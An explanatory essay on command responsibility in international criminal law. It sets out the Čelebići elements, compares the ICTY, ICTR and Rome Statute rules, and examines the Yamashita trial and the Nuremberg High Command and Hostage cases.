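# Command responsibility: when superiors answer for their subordinates' crimes in international criminal law

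## What is command responsibility?

Command responsibility is the rule of international criminal law that makes a superior criminally liable when subordinates commit war crimes, crimes against humanity or genocide and the superior fails to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or punish the perpetrators. The superior must have known or had reason to know of the crimes, and must have had effective control over the subordinates, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish their crimes, whatever the superior's title. The rule is also called superior responsibility because it applies to civilian leaders as well as military officers.

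A superior can be convicted under command responsibility without having fired a shot or given a criminal order. In *In Bemba, Command Responsibility Doctrine Ordered to Stand Down*, the law professor Diane Marie Amann (2019) argues that the doctrine holds commanders responsible for breaching a duty of their own, not for their rank. The prosecution must prove that breach, whereas strict liability requires no proof of fault. Amann gives a moral and a practical reason for the duty: commanders accept power over people whom society permits to kill, and armies depend on discipline that only commanders can impose. She adds that the doctrine matters so much in practice because international courts have few resources and many possible defendants, so they seldom try the soldiers who did the killing and try their commander instead.

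### The three elements, and a camp commander

The usual breakdown comes from a judgment of November 1998 on crimes at the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia. The court was the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the United Nations had set up in The Hague. Defence counsel wanted five elements, among them proof that the commander's failure had caused the crime. The trial judges, in the ICTY's *Delalić et al.* (1998), settled on three:

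1. a superior-subordinate relationship existed;
2. the superior knew or had reason to know that the criminal act was about to happen or had happened;
3. the superior failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the act or punish the perpetrator.

Someone must also have committed an underlying crime, which the judges treated as a precondition.

Suppose a colonel runs a wartime prison camp where night-shift guards have been beating prisoners since February. On 3 March the camp doctor sends him a report that names two guards and nine injured men. The colonel reads it and puts it in a drawer, and the beatings go on until April. All three elements of command responsibility are met because the guards answer to him, he has read the report, and he has done nothing about it.

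He failed in two duties, to prevent crimes and to punish them. He could not have prevented the February beatings, because he did not know of them, but from 3 March he could have punished the guards for them. He could have stopped the March beatings. The duty to prevent begins when a superior knows or has reason to know that a crime is coming, and the duty to punish begins only after the crime. ICTY appeal judges drew this distinction in 2008, in the case of the Bosnian general Enver Hadžihasanović and his co-accused. *Superior responsibility*, a collection by the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals (IRMCT), which took over the ICTY's remaining work, includes an extract from the ruling.

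The result changes if the men beating the prisoners belong to an intelligence service that has taken over one hut in the camp. They take orders from a ministry in the capital, and the colonel can neither discipline nor remove them. Although he knows about the beatings and does nothing, the first element fails because the men are not his subordinates. He may still be at legal risk, however. The Čelebići judges cited a commentary on the laws of war under which a commander who holds prisoners must protect them even from a hostile civilian crowd that is not officially under his authority. A prosecutor would closely examine whether the colonel's control of the gate, the keys and the electricity gave him some real power over the men in the hut.

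A superior-subordinate relationship can also exist without a formal appointment. If the appointed commandant has fled and the guards obey the colonel, the colonel is their superior. In the actual trial, according to the summary in *Prosecutor v. Delalic*, the judges convicted the camp's de facto commander but acquitted a man accused only as a superior, because they found no such relationship in his case.

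If the colonel does command the guards, but a clerk burns the doctor's report, no prisoner complains, and he sees no other sign of the beatings, the second element fails at the ICTY because he had no information that put him on notice. At the International Criminal Court (ICC), a prosecutor could still argue that a camp commandant should have known what his night shift was doing. If the report instead lies unopened on his desk, he risks conviction under either standard.

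Finally, suppose the colonel reads the report on 3 March, suspends the two guards that night, puts an officer on the night shift and sends the file to the military prosecutor, who never opens a case. The third element is then not met, because a superior does not have to punish subordinates personally, and reporting the matter to the competent authorities can be enough. In the Hadžihasanović appeal, the judges accepted a report to a municipal prosecutor, together with disciplinary sanctions, although they thought a military prosecutor would probably have been the more appropriate authority. They declined to hold the general responsible for what the municipal prosecutor might then have failed to do. But if the colonel posts the officer and does nothing to have the guards punished, a court can convict him of failing to punish them, even if the beatings stop.

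If the doctor made up the report, the colonel who filed it without replying was careless, but he does not bear command responsibility because there was no underlying crime.

### Ordering, aiding and common plans

International criminal law has other ways to hold people responsible for crimes they did not commit with their own hands. Each legal route to responsibility for a crime is called a mode of liability. The same camp example makes these modes easy to tell apart.

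If the colonel tells the guards to beat the prisoners, he has *ordered* the crime, and if he issues them truncheons for the purpose, he has *aided* it. For aiding, the ICTY judges required a contribution with a direct and substantial effect on the crime, made knowing that it would assist the perpetrator. The *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, the ICC's founding treaty, is narrower and requires the helper to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. A colonel who hands out truncheons knowing how the guards will use them, but without the purpose of facilitating the beatings, is therefore an aider at the ICTY and perhaps not at the ICC. If he, the guards and a ministry official share a plan to break the prisoners by violence, and he plays his part in it, lawyers call this *joint criminal enterprise*, shared liability for a common criminal plan. The Čelebići judges applied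 the idea to anyone who knowingly takes part in the common purpose and contributes directly and substantially to it. The Rome Statute has its own version, which covers intentional contributions to a group's crime.

In all of these the colonel actively contributes to the beatings. Under command responsibility he is liable for failing to act, and the law punishes an omission only where someone had a legal duty to act. The Čelebići judges traced this duty to the laws of war, particularly Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on armed conflict. They also noted that some writers use "direct" command responsibility for ordering crimes and "indirect" for failing to act, which can confuse readers of older material. Only failing to act is command responsibility in the strict sense.

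Command responsibility can overlap with aiding and abetting. The Čelebići judges accepted that presence at the scene may amount to aiding if it gives the perpetrators psychological support and the person present knows that it does. The appeal judges in Hadžihasanović added that subordinates will probably see a superior's failure to punish a known crime as acceptance, if not encouragement. A colonel who walks past a hut every night while beatings are under way inside may face both charges. Prosecutors often bring them together, and the Rome Statute's article on superiors applies "in addition to other grounds of criminal responsibility".

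Under command responsibility, the prosecution does not have to prove that the superior contributed to the crime or shared the perpetrators' purpose. Often it does not have to prove that the superior actually knew of the crime either. The Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge by default, "unless otherwise provided", and its article on superiors provides otherwise. However, the prosecution must prove that the superior had control over the subordinates, which it does not have to prove against someone accused of aiding a crime.

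### The courts and their texts

After the Second World War, the Allies tried German and Japanese leaders in international tribunals at Nuremberg and Tokyo, and individual states held many more trials in their own military courts. Neither tribunal's charter contained a rule on a superior's failure to act, so judges worked out the doctrine case by case. For more than four decades afterwards, no international criminal court existed to develop it further.

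The UN Security Council created the ICTY in May 1993 to try crimes committed in the former Yugoslavia since 1991. In 1994 it created a second tribunal, the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR), for the genocide there. Each had trial chambers of three judges and an appeals chamber of five. The same judges heard appeals from both, so lawyers treat the two tribunals' rulings on superiors as more or less one body of case law.

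Unlike the ICTY, the ICC is a permanent court, founded on a treaty adopted in Rome in 1998. It takes a case only if national courts are unwilling or unable to deal with it genuinely. Its judges must apply their own Statute first. ICTY rulings may persuade them but do not bind them, which matters because the two courts' statutes differ.

The rule for the ICTY is Article 7(3) of the UN Security Council's *Statute of the International Tribunal* (1993). Article 6(3) of the *Statute of the International Tribunal* for Rwanda repeats it almost word for word; the drafters changed "his" to "his or her" and adjusted the list of crimes. Article 28 of the Rome Statute splits the rule in two, with paragraph (a) for military commanders and (b) for everyone else. (The ICC's own edition prints these paragraphs as 1 and 2, although the second still refers back to "paragraph (a)".)

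| | ICTY Art. 7(3) and ICTR Art. 6(3) | Rome Statute Art. 28(a) | Rome Statute Art. 28(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Any superior | A military commander, or someone who effectively acts as one | Any other superior |
| For whose crimes | A subordinate's | Those of forces under the commander's effective command or authority, and control | Those of subordinates under the superior's effective authority and control |
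| State of mind | Knew or had reason to know | Knew or, in the circumstances at the time, should have known | Knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to the crimes |
| Stage of the crimes | About to happen, or already past | Under way or about to happen | Under way or about to happen |
| Failure | No necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or punish the perpetrators | Not every necessary and reasonable measure within the commander's power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them to the competent authorities | As in 28(a) |
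| Further conditions | None | The crimes result from a failure to exercise control properly | As in 28(a); the crimes must also concern activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control |

Most disputes in this field start from one of these cells. "Had reason to know" and "should have known" may or may not mean the same thing. The tribunals' statutes cover a subordinate who "had done so", but the Rome Statute has no equivalent words, which bears on whether a commander who arrives after the crimes can be held responsible. The Rome Statute's phrase about crimes that result from a failure of control raises again the causation argument that the defence made in the Čelebići case.

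According to Just Security's *A Commander's Duty to Punish War Crimes*, the United States proposed the Rome Statute's separate standards for military commanders and civilian superiors. This departed from earlier statements of the doctrine that the United States had accepted as existing law. As a result, a military commander is easier to convict than a civilian superior. If the colonel had been the civilian director of a state prison, the prosecution would have to show that he knew of the crimes or consciously ignored clear information about them.

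The ICTY also faced the objection that it was punishing people under rules made after the fact, which criminal law forbids. The Security Council had written its Statute in 1993 for crimes that went back to 1991. The Čelebići judges therefore asked whether command responsibility was already part of customary international law, the rules that bind states and individuals without any treaty because states follow them as law. After reviewing the post-war trials, Additional Protocol I and several military manuals, they concluded that it was. They also quoted the regulations of the old Yugoslav army, which held a commander personally responsible if he "knew or could have known" that his men were preparing to violate the laws of war and took no measures against it.

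### Before 1945

Rulers punished captains for their men's crimes long before any of these courts existed. Commentators often cite an ordinance that Charles VII of France issued at Orléans on 2 November 1439 to control his own soldiers. The surrounding clauses, as printed in *Ordonnances des Rois de France*, forbid troops to tear timbers out of houses for firewood, stop labourers from working or rob travellers on the roads. The clause on captains makes each captain or lieutenant answer for his company's excesses from the moment a complaint reaches him. He must seize the offender at once and hand him over to justice. If he fails to do so, covers the matter up or delays, he suffers the penalty that the offender would have suffered. The French text also covers offenders who escape through negligence, which the English version quoted by *Just Security* omits.

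The colonel who left the report in his drawer would also have been held responsible under this clause. But the clause required a captain to act only after he received a complaint, and it did not require him to prevent crimes.

The American Articles of War, adopted by the Second Continental Congress on 30 June 1775, contain a very similar rule. An officer had to keep good order and redress abuses "to the utmost of his power". If he received a complaint that soldiers had beaten or ill-treated people and refused or failed to see justice done, a court-martial was to punish him as if he had committed the offence himself. He also had to see that the victims received reparation, as far as the offender's wages allowed.

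Both were domestic rules of discipline. The step into international law is usually dated to the Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare, which grants the rights of war to militias and volunteer corps only if, among other conditions, they have a commander "responsible for his subordinates". That phrase helps define who counts as a lawful fighter, but it attaches no criminal penalty to a commander who fails in that responsibility.

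The idea of punishing superiors for failing to act entered international discussion in 1919. A commission of the Paris peace conference recommended a tribunal for those who had ordered violations of the laws of war and for those who knew of violations and could have intervened but did not prevent or repress them. Liability for the second group thus required control, actual knowledge and failure to act. The states never set up the tribunal. In August 1944 a French ordinance on war crimes instead treated superiors as accomplices if they had organised or tolerated their subordinates' crimes. According to the Čelebići judges' account of the international cases, the officers of an American military commission in Manila were the first judges to convict a commander for failing to act, when they tried the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita in late 1945.

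## Was General Yamashita convicted of crimes he knew nothing about?

The five American officers who sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death in Manila never stated whether he knew of his troops' crimes. They found that Japanese soldiers had committed atrocities all over the Philippines and that he had failed to control them. Lawyers still disagree about what state of mind, if any, the officers thought was required to convict a commander on that ground.

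### The command and the killings

Yamashita took command of Japan's Fourteenth Army Group in the Philippines on 9 October 1944, and American forces landed on Leyte eleven days later. He was short of food, petrol and experienced staff. His lawyers said that only about 120,000 of the roughly 300,000 Japanese troops on Luzon, the main island, were under his command when he arrived, and that other units were added one at a time over the following months. From mid-November he was also the senior Japanese commander in the Philippines and in effect the military governor.

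In late December Yamashita moved his headquarters out of Manila and later set it up at Baguio, in the mountains. He testified that he had ordered his forces to evacuate the capital. Many of the troops who stayed belonged to the navy, and he had held only tactical command of them since early January. *Command Responsibility for War Crimes* (Parks, 1973) summarises trial evidence that Japanese troops in Manila killed more than 8,000 unarmed civilians and wounded or mistreated more than 7,000 others between 6 and 20 February 1945. On 12 February troops bayoneted or burned to death more than 2,500 people in the town of Calamba, and on 24 February they killed between 6,000 and 8,000 men in San Pablo. Prisoners of war and interned civilians starved in the camps.

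### The trial

Yamashita surrendered on 3 September 1945. Three weeks later, the US Army charged him with failing in his duty to control his troops, "permitting them to commit brutal atrocities and other high crimes". The charge did not allege that he had committed or ordered any of them.

The fullest official account of the trial is *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita* (1948), by the United Nations War Crimes Commission, an Allied body that published reports of war crimes trials but had no part in judging him. The court was an American military commission of five army officers, none of them a lawyer. The prosecutor told them they were "an executive body, and not a judicial body". Under rules issued by General Douglas MacArthur, they could admit hearsay, sworn written statements and anything else they thought a reasonable person would find useful as proof.

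The prosecution first listed 64 sets of crimes, then added 59 more on 29 October, the day it began calling witnesses. Defence counsel, who had seen the new list three days earlier, asked for two more weeks, but the officers trying the case refused. The officers also refused to dismiss the case after counsel argued that the prosecutors accused Yamashita of no act or omission, only of "having been something", namely the commander.

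The commission heard 286 witnesses. The defence hardly disputed the atrocities, so the argument was about Yamashita's own part in them. According to *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita*, a few prosecution witnesses tied him to the killings directly. Narciso Lapus, who had been secretary to Artemio Ricarte, a Filipino general who sided with the Japanese, testified that Ricarte had told him of an order from Yamashita to destroy Manila and wipe out any population that favoured the Americans. Joaquin Galang said he had heard Yamashita refuse to withdraw the order, with Ricarte's young grandson interpreting. The grandson then testified that he had interpreted no such conversation. American forces were holding both Lapus and Galang as suspected collaborators.

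Colonel Hideo Nishiharu was a more serious witness because he had been Yamashita's chief legal officer. He said that on 14 December 1944 he told Yamashita there was no time to try a large number of suspected guerrillas and suggested leaving their punishment to tribunal officers and the military police, and that Yamashita nodded. According to the War Crimes Commission, about 600 people were then executed after only an investigation by two officers. Parks connects the conversation with some 2,000 cases described by an interpreter from Nishiharu's office. Yamashita denied that the conversation took place, and his chief of staff, Akira Muto, denied that Nishiharu had made such a report. Nishiharu had an obvious interest in attributing the decision to a superior. Even if he told the truth, his evidence concerned guerrilla suspects in December, not the massacres of February.

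Yamashita said he had not known about the rest. The American advance had gradually cut his communications until, he testified, "I found myself completely out of touch with the situation." He said he could order the naval troops in Manila to advance or retreat but had no power to discipline them. If he was telling the truth, his position was much like that of the camp colonel whose clerk burned the doctor's report. The prosecutors replied that he had received reports on guerrilla activity from Batangas, where they alleged that troops had massacred more than 25,000 civilians. They also pointed out that Muto had conceded that an officer commanding another service's troops had the authority and the duty to restrain them.

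### What the five officers wrote

On 7 December the officers announced their verdict. They called it "absurd" to treat a commander as a murderer or rapist because one of his soldiers had committed murder or rape. But they said that where such crimes were widespread and there was "no effective attempt by a commander to discover and control the criminal acts", a court might hold him responsible, "even criminally liable", depending on the nature of the acts and the circumstances.

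The military commission found that Yamashita's troops had committed a series of atrocities, which were not sporadic and which Japanese officers and non-commissioned officers had in many cases "methodically supervised". It also found that he had "failed to provide effective control of [his] troops as was required by the circumstances". It found him guilty as charged and sentenced him to hang.

Neither conclusion mentions knowledge. The wording covers a commander who knew of crimes and did nothing, since he made no effective attempt to control his troops. The word "discover" suggests that ignorance is no excuse either, since a commander who already knows of a crime has nothing to discover. Taken literally, "effective" would even condemn a commander who tried hard to find out but failed because the enemy had cut his telephone lines.

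The rest of the text does little to settle whether Yamashita knew of the crimes. The officers convicted him "as charged", and the charge included permitting the crimes, which usually means knowing about them. They also described the prosecution's argument that he must have "wilfully permitted" or "secretly ordered" crimes on such a scale, but they did not say whether they accepted it.

### What the Supreme Court decided

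Yamashita's lawyers asked the U.S. Supreme Court to intervene, and on 4 February 1946 it refused by six votes to two, with Justice Robert Jackson taking no part. Chief Justice Harlan Stone, writing for the majority, treated the case as a question about the military commission's power to try Yamashita, not his guilt. Stone held that the Army had lawfully created the commission and that it could sit after the fighting had ended. He also held that the rules of evidence for American courts-martial did not apply to an enemy soldier on trial for war crimes. The Geneva Convention's rules on trying prisoners of war did not apply either, because in his view they covered only offences committed in captivity.

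He also had to decide whether the charge described a violation of the law of war, because without one the commission had no authority. Stone held that it did. An army commander had a duty to take "such appropriate measures as are within his power" to control his troops, and could be held personally responsible if he failed to do so and crimes followed. His main reason was that the law could hardly protect civilians and prisoners if the commander of an invading army were free to neglect their protection. He cited treaties in support, including the 1907 Hague clause on responsible commanders and another that requires an occupying commander to restore public order as far as he can.

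"We do not here appraise the evidence on which petitioner was convicted," Stone wrote. He left it to the officers in Manila to decide what Yamashita had done to prevent the crimes and whether it was enough. He gave no opinion on whether admitting hearsay had been wise.

Stone went a little further in one footnote, writing that the military commission, "upon the facts found, could properly find petitioner guilty". Since the commission had made no finding that Yamashita knew of the crimes, a reader could take this to mean that none was needed. I would not put that much weight on a footnote in an opinion that disclaims any view of the evidence. Stone did, however, take care to address a commander's *ability* to act. He cited an American military order of 1901 under which an officer was not guilty of failing to prevent a murder unless he had "the power to prevent" it, and he noted that nobody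 claimed the commission had punished Yamashita for failing to do things beyond his control.

### The dissents

Justice Frank Murphy thought the charge stated no recognised war crime. No one had alleged that Yamashita committed the atrocities, ordered them or knew of them. In Murphy's paraphrase, the victorious Americans, who had caused much of the disorder themselves, were accusing him of "the crime of inefficiency in controlling your troops". Murphy thought the Hague phrase about a responsible commander probably meant one who answered to a higher authority, and that the rule on public order did not cover a general under overwhelming attack.

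Murphy also made a strong point about the US Army's own manual, which had once provided for punishing commanders "under whose authority" troops committed war crimes. On 15 November 1944, five weeks into Yamashita's command, the Army replaced that sentence with one covering those who violated the laws of war and those who gave the orders. The earlier American cases that Murphy accepted involved officers who had ordered a crime, or had known that one was coming and had the power to stop it.

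Parks is only partly right to argue that Murphy objected to the facts and not to the standard. Parks relies on Murphy's concession elsewhere in the dissent that "inaction or negligence may give rise to liability". Murphy did leave room for punishing clear failures to prevent atrocities, but he also wrote that international law did not attempt to define a commander's duties under constant assault.

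Justice Wiley Rutledge, in a dissent that Murphy joined, mainly objected that the trial was unfair. The defence had almost no time to prepare for 123 sets of allegations, and the officers first ruled against relying on written statements alone, then reversed themselves. Rutledge also regarded knowledge as an essential element of the crime. He observed that "permitting" could mean "allowing" or merely "not preventing", and he considered such ambiguity unacceptable in a capital case.

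Rutledge wrongly accepted defence counsel's claim, which the government had not disputed, that the only proof of Yamashita's knowledge was written statements that the defence could not test by cross-examination. He admitted that he had been unable to check this fully. Lapus, Galang and Nishiharu all testified in person, and the defence cross-examined Nishiharu at length.

MacArthur confirmed the sentence on 7 February, and the Army hanged Yamashita on 23 February 1946.

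### Was it strict liability?

If the officers convicted Yamashita simply because he was in command, they applied strict liability. The idea became politically charged during the Vietnam War. In a January 1971 television interview, Telford Taylor, a former Nuremberg prosecutor, said that American leaders might well meet the same end as Yamashita if they were judged by the standard applied to him.

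The main evidence for this reading is that the officers made no finding that Yamashita knew of the crimes, or even that he had received a warning. They also remarked that senior Japanese commanders seemed to operate "in a vacuum" by the standards of American generals. In a plea for clemency, Yamashita's lawyers protested that no general should hang for the customs of his own army.

The officers who tried Yamashita rejected liability by rank, calling it absurd. They asked whether the commander had made an effective attempt to control his men and what the circumstances required. Their "principal considerations" included the tactical situation and the training and character of his staff and troops. None of this would matter under strict liability. Even the clemency plea described the offence as "unintentional ordinary negligence", and negligence is a kind of fault.

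Parks makes the best-known argument against the strict-liability reading. He blames the confusion on an "ill-worded" opinion by officers without legal training, and on a 1949 book by Frank Reel, one of Yamashita's defence counsel. Reel wrote that the officers lost patience with Nishiharu and dismissed his evidence. Parks quotes more of the exchange, which shows the officers were impatient with Reel's questions. Parks was a Marine Corps major who taught at the US Army's school for military lawyers, and he was writing after a court-martial had acquitted Captain Ernest Medina over the My Lai massacre. He was not neutral about how strictly courts should judge commanders, but he gives transcript references throughout.

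I find him persuasive on this narrow point, but he does not really answer a weaker version of the objection. If the officers demanded more control than anyone in Yamashita's position could have exercised, their standard would have worked like strict liability, whatever they called it. Whether they did depends on how bad Yamashita's communications were, which the Supreme Court declined to examine.

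### Did they infer that he knew?

Parks thinks the evidence refuted Yamashita's claim that he didn't know of the crimes. He points to the number of atrocities and victims, the area they covered, the similar methods and the frequent presence of officers. In Manila, soldiers typically gathered people in a house or large building, killed them in ways that saved ammunition, and burned or buried the bodies. A captured order of 13 February directed troops to kill everyone in or near the city except Japanese and Filipino collaborators. Another recommended collecting bodies in houses already due to be burned, because disposing of the bodies was "troublesome". The prosecutors had argued from the start that Yamashita must have known of crimes this notorious unless he deliberately avoided finding out.

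This evidence proves that somebody planned the killings. It is weaker proof that Yamashita planned them or heard about them, because the two captured orders came from formations below his headquarters. The defence argued that men disobeying his orders would hardly have reported it to him. Inferring his knowledge from the scale of the killings depends on the assumption that news was reaching him.

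The Army's legal reviewers doubted Yamashita's claim of ignorance. The reviewer at MacArthur's headquarters noted that General Yokoyama, one of Yamashita's subordinates, had admitted being in contact with troops in Manila until 20 February and with Yamashita until June. The reviewer thought someone must have reported the massacre of 8,000 people. Parks also cites the later Tokyo trial of Muto, who pleaded ignorance on much the same evidence. The judges called his defence "wholly incredible". Their opinion carries weight because they were lawyers from eleven countries, but it concerned Muto rather than Yamashita.

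But the officers in Manila heard this argument and did not adopt it. If they had believed Lapus and Galang, they could have found that Yamashita ordered the killings.

### Did they punish him for not finding out?

Negligence fits the officers' words best. They wrote of a commander's attempt to "discover" crimes and noted, apparently with disapproval, that the Japanese commanders had made no personal inspections or independent checks. In closing, the prosecutors had called the case one of "criminal negligence" and argued that Yamashita had a duty to know what his troops were doing.

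There was good evidence that Yamashita had not tried to find out what his troops were doing. He had ordered the suppression of armed guerrillas and left the methods to his subordinates, and according to the prosecutors he admitted that he never asked how the military police worked. He never inspected a prison camp. From 31 October 1944 the Japanese held 400 disabled American prisoners at Fort McKinley, crowded into one building and fed on boiled rice and greens, with some rotten meat once a week. Yamashita's headquarters were within walking distance at the same fort until 23 December, so broken communications cannot explain why he did not know about those men.

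The first Army reviewer, writing two days after the verdict, concluded that Yamashita "knew or had the means to know" of the crimes, and that failing to inform himself was a criminal dereliction of duty. The United Nations War Crimes Commission similarly described the prosecution's case as being that Yamashita knew or must have known, "and/or" that he did not take the steps international law required to find out. It called the evidence on his knowledge "conflicting".

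There was little precedent for convicting a commander for failing to find out about crimes. According to Parks's own survey, most Allied rules on the eve of the trials punished commanders who had ordered crimes or had known of them and failed to prevent them. Only the American definition extended to a commander who had notice. The defence therefore had some reason to complain that the officers had "created a new crime". The clearest examples of Yamashita's neglect also concerned the camps and the military police, while the gravest crimes took place in Manila and Batangas, where it is much less certain what he could have learned or stopped.

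### What the record can settle

By their own account, the officers did not convict Yamashita for his rank alone. They had evidence from which they could have concluded that he knew of the crimes, but they did not say that they had.

The verdict does not show what each member of the commission believed. They voted by secret ballot, and a conviction needed a two-thirds majority, or four of the five. Those four did not have to agree on a reason. One may have believed Nishiharu, while another may have doubted him but thought it criminal that Yamashita never looked at the prisoners beside his own headquarters.

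The trial also did not settle whether Yamashita in fact knew about the crimes in Manila. Parks mentions, without vouching for it, a claim by the writer David Bergamini that Tokyo ordered Yamashita's subordinates to massacre Filipinos and that they did so despite his efforts to stop them. If the claim is true, Yamashita lied about not knowing, and the officers who judged him may still have hanged a man who had tried to prevent the crimes.

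## What did the Nuremberg judges expect commanders to find out?

After the main Nuremberg trial of Göring and other Nazi leaders, American judges held further trials there, two of which concerned generals. The Hostage case, decided in February 1948, dealt with commanders in the Balkans. The High Command case, decided that October, dealt with commanders from the eastern front and officers of Hitler's supreme command. Both tribunals applied an occupation law, Control Council Law No. 10, which had no rule on commanders who failed to act. It covered anyone who ordered or abetted a crime, took "a consenting part" in it or was connected with plans that involved it. The judges therefore had to decide when a general who did nothing had consented to a crime.

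### The right to trust subordinates

In the US Military Tribunal Nuremberg's *High Command Trial* (1948), prosecutors argued that a general who commands occupied territory is responsible for the crimes committed there, whoever commits them and whatever limits his own superiors have put on his authority. The three judges disagreed, reasoning that a high commander in a modern army has to delegate much of his job and cannot follow every operation of his subordinates, let alone every administrative measure. They said he may assume that responsible officers will carry out their tasks lawfully. They added that the President of the United States commands all American forces, and nobody could charge him with their crimes for that reason alone.

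The judges required "a personal dereliction" by the commander. Either the crime had to be directly traceable to him, or his failure to supervise had to amount to criminal negligence. For negligence, they required "a wanton, immoral disregard of the action of his subordinates amounting to acquiescence".

This test combines neglect and acquiescence, which do not fit together easily. A general can neglect to supervise his troops without knowing what they are doing, but he cannot acquiesce in crimes he has never heard of. Elsewhere in the judgment, the judges held that the commander of an occupied area was responsible only if he knew of the crimes and then took part, acquiesced or criminally neglected to intervene. Where prosecutors relied on acquiescence in murders by the SS security services, they also had to prove when the commander had learned of them.

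The murders by the Einsatzgruppen, mobile killing units of the SS security services, raised the hardest questions in the case. These units operated in the areas of the German armies in the Soviet Union and murdered Jews and others in huge numbers. The generals argued that the state had authorised the units and so had taken them out of the army's hands. The judges rejected this because every one of the generals also denied knowing of any state murder programme, and a commander could not rely on a limit to his authority that he did not know about. The generals held "executive power", the power to govern the territory they occupied, and so had a duty to stop illegal killings, which left only the question of whether they had known about them.

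The prosecutors argued, as the prosecution had against Yamashita, that the generals must have known of killing on such a scale. One Einsatzgruppe had killed some 90,000 people, largely in the area of a single army. But the judges refused to presume that the generals knew. The killers had reported their mass murders to Berlin through their own channels and disguised some of them as pogroms by local people. They had also done ordinary security work behind the front, which explained their presence. A general's reliable sources were orders from above and reports from below, and subordinates had reasons to leave crimes out of their reports.

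The judges conceded that some reports the Einsatzgruppen sent to army headquarters had listed Jews and Gypsies as separate categories of people executed. A staff officer who read such a list had good reason to ask questions. The judges did not develop the point further and went on to examine the evidence for each defendant separately.

### Two field marshals on the same front

Wilhelm von Leeb commanded Army Group North, which had 500,000 to 600,000 soldiers, from the invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 until January 1942. Georg von Kuechler led one of the armies under him and then succeeded him. Von Leeb was sentenced to three years in prison and von Kuechler to twenty.

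Von Leeb's units had murdered captured Soviet political officers under Hitler's Commissar Order, which the army high command had sent directly to the armies below him. He had protested to his superiors several times and told his subordinate commanders that he opposed the order, and the judges could not see what more he could have done short of open defiance. They also cleared him of responsibility for illegal executions by the Einsatzgruppe in his area. Reports of the executions had reached corps, army and rear-area headquarters, but nobody proved that they had reached his own. He did hear of one massacre, at Kovno, and took steps to prevent another in the same army's area.

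Von Leeb's post also helped him. He directed military operations with a smaller staff than the armies under him had, and his subordinates were responsible for matters such as the care of prisoners. The judges convicted him only for passing on the Barbarossa Jurisdiction Order, which let officers have civilians shot on suspicion. He had added no safeguard against its abuse. The conviction was therefore for something he did, rather than for simply failing to act.

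Many of the findings against von Kuechler also concerned his own orders, including orders to deport civilians. But the judges convicted him of one set of killings without proof that he had passed on the orders for them. After he took over the army group, its headquarters received many reports over a long period that his units were illegally executing Red Army soldiers and recaptured prisoners. The judges presumed that he had learned the substance of these reports, and his own testimony suggested that he had. They found no sign that he had tried to correct this, so they held him responsible for what his subordinates had done.

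The judges also convicted von Kuechler of neglecting prisoners of war while he led the 18th Army. The army's war diary for 4 November 1941 recorded that ten prisoners were dying every night from exhaustion. Five days later, the figure given at a conference with the army's chief of staff was 100 a day. Von Kuechler could hardly say he was unaware of conditions in the camps, since he told the court that he had visited every one in his area.

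Von Kuechler said that he had not known his units were executing political officers, but the judges inferred from reports his subordinates had sent up to him that he did know. Although their remark "It was his business to know" sounds stricter than the test, they went on to say that his staff would surely have shown him the reports if he had announced that he opposed the order. They cleared him of most of the Einsatzgruppe's killings, on much the same grounds as von Leeb, but found that he had agreed to a plan to have the SS security service kill some 230 women patients of an asylum.

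### List and the duty to ask for reports

Eight months earlier, the judges in the Hostage case had expected more of a commander. The leading defendant was Field Marshal Wilhelm List. *The Hostages Trial* (1949), by the United Nations War Crimes Commission, summarises his case. List was the senior German commander in Yugoslavia and Greece from June 1941 until illness forced him to step down on 15 October. As guerrilla attacks grew, German forces shot civilians in reprisal. General Franz Boehme, List's subordinate in Serbia, ordered his units to shoot a hundred prisoners or hostages for each German killed and fifty for each one wounded. On 9 October he informed List that his forces were shooting about 2,000 Communists and Jews in reprisal for 22 dead.

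List argued in his defence that SS and police units outside his tactical command had carried out many of the executions. He also said that he had never signed an order to kill hostages or set a ratio, that he disagreed with many of the orders from Germany, and that he had asked for more troops. According to the Commission, the evidence supported him. That is generous to List, because on 4 October he had told one of his generals to hold suspects as hostages and shoot them if attacks occurred in their home districts.

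The judges treated the commanding general of occupied territory as a special case. He has to keep order, punish crime and protect lives, and he cannot excuse himself by saying that the killers took orders from someone else. The law therefore treats him as having notice of what happens in his territory. He can demand reports on anything within his power, and if a report is incomplete he must ask for another. The judges wrote that a general who fails to obtain full information "is in no position to plead his own dereliction as a defence".

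The judges also held that a commanding general could not ordinarily deny knowing what was in reports that reached him, even if he never read them, because subordinates sent them for his benefit. The word "ordinarily" left room for generals who had lost touch because of some unexpected event, though the judges thought such cases unusual. Yamashita, who said the American advance had cut his communications, might have tried to use this exception.

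The judges decided List's case by these rules. They held that the reports sent to him gave him notice of the unlawful killing of thousands of people. They said that he had "not once" condemned the killings or called anyone to account, and they sentenced him to life imprisonment for failing to end the killings and prevent more. General Walter Kuntze, who stood in for List from late October 1941, also received a life sentence. He claimed that he had never heard of any action against Jews or Gypsies in the region. The judges pointed to the reports he had received and said he could not escape punishment by closing his eyes to what he was "obliged to know".

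The United Nations War Crimes Commission observed that these reports made the prosecutors' task easier than it had been against Yamashita. Because List had the reports, the judges did not need the broadest part of the rule to convict him. His case therefore does not show whether they would have imprisoned a general for failing to ask about crimes that nobody had reported.

### The men who handled the paper

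Hermann Foertsch was List's chief of staff. The judges had no doubt that he knew of the unlawful killings, but they acquitted him. He had no command authority in the field, he had tried to have some of the unlawful orders withdrawn, and they found no act of his that showed criminal intent. They said that knowledge alone was not enough, and that to be guilty he had to have ordered or abetted the crimes or taken a consenting part in them. They also acquitted another defendant, Kurt von Geitner, because he had not taken a consenting part and had no authority to prevent the crimes.

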